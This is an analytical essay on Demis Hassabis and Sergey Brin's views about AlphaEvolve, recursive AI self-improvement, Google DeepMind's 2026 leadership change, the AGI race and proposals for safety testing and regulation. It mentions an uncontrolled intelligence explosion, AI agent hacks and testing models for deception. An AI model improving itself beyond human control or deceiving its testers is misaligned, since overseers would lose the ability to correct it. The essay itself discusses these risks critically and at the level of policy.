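Asked whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people, Hassabis replied, "No, not an uncontrolled one," according to The Singju Post. He called AlphaEvolve an interesting first experiment and agreed that progress might accelerate if someone discovered a self-improvement loop.

Hassabis knew that self-improvement loops could work in games. AlphaZero started with random play and learned chess or Go in less than 24 hours by playing against itself. But games have simple, precise rules, and he said it remained to be seen whether the approach would work in the much messier real world. On Hard Fork he called AlphaEvolve "very nascent" self-improvement. It still had a human in the loop, and it was improving existing tasks by a few percentage points without a step change.

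The evidence supports him. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop took months. If AlphaEvolve had found another 1% saving in training time every three months, the savings would have added up to about 4% a year, far less than the sixfold annual improvement Ho and colleagues estimated. An explosion would also require that the gains not shrink too quickly. If each gain were half the size of the last, an initial gain of 1% would lead to only about 2% in total, however many rounds followed.

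Google reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI was doing much more of the company's work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, though the company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

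The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict this. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, noted that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the self-improvement ran on its own.

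The claims are mostly compatible. Kavukcuoglu was using the term broadly, to include AI that helps researchers design and debug new models. That help can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year just to maintain its pace, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after Google had released three more models, so things may have changed since the October report.

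The two accounts are harder to reconcile on Argon, the first of the four models. In October, Google had attributed Argon's unusually high score to computing power and organisation, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave self-improvement much of the credit for the whole series. Google's explanation is more convincing because the company had compared Argon with a measured trend. It also counts against Brin's guess that algorithms would matter more than computing power, at least for this model.

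Neither account resolves Hassabis's doubt about the messy world, because both describe work that engineers can test on a computer. According to Faisal, AI was helping Google design model architectures, tune settings, generate training data and fix bugs, while AlphaEvolve writes programs.

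## The race, Brin's return and Hassabis's answers on safety

Kantrowitz said on stage that building AGI had become a race and asked Brin whether that was why he had come back to Google. Brin said it wasn't, and that no computer scientist should be retired at such a time because there had never been a greater problem to work on. According to The Singju Post, he added that "we fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI".

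Brin, who had retired in 2019, may have come back out of curiosity and still wanted to win. He had lived through the rise of the web and the mobile phone, and he found AI more scientifically exciting than either and expected it to change the world more. His account of his working days also suggests curiosity. He went deep into the technical details of Gemini's text models, both pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and post-training, which then shapes how it behaves. He called this a luxury, possible because people like Hassabis were "minding the shop".

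A memo Brin sent to Google's staff earlier in 2025 sounds more like racing. As Roose paraphrased it on The New York Times' podcast Hard Fork, Brin told employees that they were in the home stretch to AGI and needed to be back in the office, working all the time. When Roose asked Hassabis whether he felt the same, he answered with a chess term: "I think we are past the middle game, that's for sure." He added that he had been working every hour there was for 20 years, and that two, five or ten years were all short for a change this large. So he agreed with Brin that AGI was getting closer, but didn't treat that as a reason to start working harder.

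### One winner or several

Kantrowitz also asked whether it would be "game over" once one company had AGI, or whether Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and China might each have it. Brin supposed one organisation or country would get there first and others would follow. He said Google and its rivals soon matched each other's advances, and he thought seeing that something was possible inspired others to do it.

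Hassabis was more interested in making the first systems reliable and safe, so that people could "shard off" many more systems from them, perhaps including a personal AGI for everyone. These would have safe architectures "provably underneath them". Engineers can prove that some programs will never do certain things, but in 2025 nobody could prove anything comparable about the behaviour of a large language model.

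The two answers don't fit together well. Brin describes rivals copying the idea behind an advance and building their own systems with it. They don't have to copy the safety work, and a company in a hurry might not. Hassabis's plan works only if most later AGIs descend from the safe one, so the safe AGI's builder would have to share it widely or stay ahead for a long time.

### Who runs Gemini now

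Competition since then has looked much as Brin described. Google's Gemini 3 briefly overtook its rivals in November 2025, but new models from Anthropic and OpenAI soon put Google behind again, according to the Reuters investigation *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026). In April 2026, just after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, Brin told hundreds of employees that Google DeepMind had to move faster.

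On 5 August, Google announced that Hassabis would move from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and become chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, would succeed him. Pichai presented this as a promotion, writing that Hassabis was "stepping up" (ANI, *Alphabet AI Shakeup*, 2026). Hassabis said that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time for "the big picture". He would also keep running Isomorphic Labs.

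The press described a company in more trouble. Nolan wrote in Fortune that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June launch target. Reuters' sources said Google had delayed its new flagship model because it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to start a company that would automate research.

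The Financial Times spoke to 12 people familiar with Google and described a transfer of power from London to Silicon Valley. According to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng, Kavukcuoglu had moved to California in 2025 and led Gemini's development from a desk next to Brin's. Some senior people at Google thought Hassabis paid too little attention to making money, and his decision to give AlphaFold away was one source of friction. But according to a summary by the financial news site Wallstreetcn, a person close to Google disputed the talk of tension and pointed out that Hassabis had led Gemini's original launch. A friend said Hassabis was relieved and excited, partly because he wouldn't have to move to the United States, according to a second ifeng article.

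These accounts differ more about motives than events, and the motives are compatible. Hassabis may have wanted to stop managing, while Google wanted a manager more focused on products. Google's statement leaves out the problems, but anonymous sources at a company during a reorganisation may have grievances of their own.

The change in August may also have been smaller than the headlines suggested. Five of Reuters' sources said Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing model development for more than a year, and two said Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to deputies soon after starting it in 2023. If they are right, other people were already running much of the operation when Brin thanked Hassabis for running it.

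Brin still has no executive title. One of Reuters' sources said Brin uses his influence as a co-founder to steer resources towards particular areas, including AI that improves itself. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his involvement, so it is hard to say how many decisions are his.

In the months before the reshuffle, Pichai and other Google executives said that the company was at the frontier in some areas, such as video generation, and committed to catching up in the rest, according to Cai. Pichai told staff in August that Google had the talent, computing power and distribution to compete, Nolan reported. Google released its four Gemini 4 models later, in October and November.

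### Should Google have told people about AlphaEvolve sooner?

The Hard Fork hosts relayed an objection from someone who works on AI safety. This person found the AlphaEvolve experiments fascinating but disliked that Google had used the system internally for months before telling the public. Their concern was that if Google did this with a system that could slightly improve AI, it might do the same with AGI.

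Hassabis replied that AlphaEvolve was far too limited to pose any AGI-type risk. He said a laboratory should test a system carefully before release but also needs outside criticism, and that Google DeepMind gave some people early access, sometimes including government safety institutes. One of the hosts pointed out that Google had gone beyond testing AlphaEvolve and had been using it to run its data centres more efficiently and to speed up the training of its models. Hassabis said he didn't know the details of the process and that in its first months the system had been a narrower tool.

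Hassabis was probably right that the risk was low, since AlphaEvolve's gains were small and people supervised it. But the critic was worried about habits, which are easier to form while the stakes are low, and hadn't said that AlphaEvolve was dangerous. Hassabis never said at what point Google would tell outsiders about a more powerful system.

He came closest when he said that things would become more serious once AlphaEvolve was part of the "main branch" of development, and that it was currently separate from Gemini. That distinction is doubtful, because AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models and had already helped to train them. The delay was also longer than the objection implied, because Google had been using AlphaEvolve's data-centre scheduling rule for over a year.

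### What the public finds that testers don't

The hosts had noticed that people seemed to talk less about safety as AI became more powerful, and asked Hassabis whether he was still as committed to it. He said he was, but he had changed his mind about releasing AI to the public. Five or ten years earlier, he might have preferred to keep it in the laboratory and share it with academics. Now he thought it had been useful to let the public try it, because a testing team has 100 or perhaps 1,000 people, while tens of millions use the product.

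The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a fault appears once in every million conversations. If 1,000 testers have 100 conversations each, there is about a 10% chance that any of them will see it. Ten million users having one conversation each would see it about ten times.

Finding faults through public release works well when they are harmless the first few times, such as a wrong answer or an odd reply. It is a bad way to discover that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the person who finds out may use it. Hassabis recognised this, saying the industry had been fortunate to learn while its systems were "not that powerful or risky". His argument for public release therefore gets weaker as the models become more capable.

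### "Very serious" in two or three years

Hassabis expected things to get "very serious" in two to three years, between mid-2027 and mid-2028, once agents became really capable. Before then, he wanted a step change in research on how to analyse and control these systems.

At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, Hassabis described the year's hacks involving AI agents as "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). Microsoft's Brad Smith told the same summit that the year had been "sobering" and asked for safety brakes on AI and new laws.

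Hassabis didn't think AI was powerful enough yet to cause major damage, but said bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security didn't catch up. This points to late 2027 or 2028, close to his original window, so he has been fairly consistent. It is too early to say whether he was right about the most serious harm, but the smaller incidents show that AI agents could cause real problems well before the date he gave.

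### Rules for everyone

Hassabis told the Hard Fork hosts that safety "has got to be international", because companies in different countries were building a technology that would affect everyone. He wanted countries to agree on what AI should be used for and on benchmarks for testing whether it was safe and reliable. He admitted that no such benchmarks existed.

They were still missing, at least as an international standard, at the end of 2026. King Charles hosted AI leaders including Hassabis in Scotland in September, but *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reported that the leaders made no commitments. Google DeepMind again called for international standards at the Dublin summit the next month (Aristegui Noticias, *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro*, 2026). Hassabis had warned on Hard Fork that international agreement would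 be "pretty difficult".

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body that wouldn't depend on a treaty, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). It would be modelled on the industry-funded regulator that supervises Wall Street brokers. AI companies would at first voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. If the tests worked well, every model, foreign or domestic, would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

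This is much more concrete than anything he said in May 2025, and the size of the American market would give foreign companies a reason to cooperate. It would have less influence on a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, since people elsewhere could still use a version that had failed the tests. According to Axios, the testing begins shortly before release, so it wouldn't have covered the months when Google used AlphaEvolve internally.

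Hassabis hoped the body would be working by the end of 2026. In May he told a Stanford audience that he favoured "smart, targeted" regulation over static rules, which would struggle to keep up with the risks, The Stanford Daily reported. In Dublin he wanted a balance between regulating AI and using it, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, was more impatient, saying of regulation "The sooner, the better" in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026). Hassabis's own timetable makes waiting harder to defend. He told Axios that dangerous abilities could be in freely available models within 18 months, and a law can easily take that long to pass and implement.

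### Export controls and China

On Hard Fork, the hosts asked Hassabis what role export controls should play. The United States was limiting which countries could buy its best AI chips. Hassabis wasn't sure it was a good idea for many places to be able to train the most advanced models, but he also wanted the world to adopt Western technology. He said that if there were an easy answer, he would be "shouting from the rooftops".

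The two aims conflict less than he suggested. A country can use an American model over the internet without owning the chips to train one, so the United States could restrict training while still encouraging adoption. But some governments won't want to depend on a service that Washington can switch off, and they may choose Chinese technology instead.

Hassabis's answer about China was more hopeful than the question. He thought AI was caught up in wider geopolitical changes, and that as it grew more powerful, countries would realise they were "all in this together". He also hoped AGI would take longer to arrive, to leave time for cooperation, at least among scientists. In July 2026 he told Axios that AGI was "probably only a few short years away".

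### Wanting more time and wanting to be first

Hassabis wanted longer timelines, while his company intended to reach AGI before anyone else. A few months before the interviews, he had given the best argument for doing both when he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that powerful agents "are going to be built" because they will be so useful to science and the economy. If that is true, Google can't prevent AGI by staying out of the race and would only leave the decisions to companies that might care less about safety.

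Leading also brings influence. Before publishing his July plan, Hassabis briefed the Trump administration, the heads of other AI companies and European officials. They would have had less reason to listen to him if his laboratory had been far behind. A leading company may also be able to act with some caution, because it could still be ahead after a short delay.

The argument against racing is that every company can say the same thing about its rivals, and if they all act on it, AGI comes sooner. Being ahead helps safety only if the leader uses its lead to slow down. Google's lead in November 2025 was short, and when the company fell behind again, Brin told staff to speed up. A lead of a few months might leave time for some extra testing, but not for an international agreement that takes years to negotiate.

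A coordinated slowdown would solve much of this problem, because no company would have to stop alone and lose its place. That makes it the most promising part of Hassabis's July plan, but also the hardest to achieve, since it would have to include China to work for long. Without one, the case for racing depends on what the leading company would do if its own model looked dangerous. In May 2025, neither Hassabis nor Brin said what would make Google hold Gemini back.
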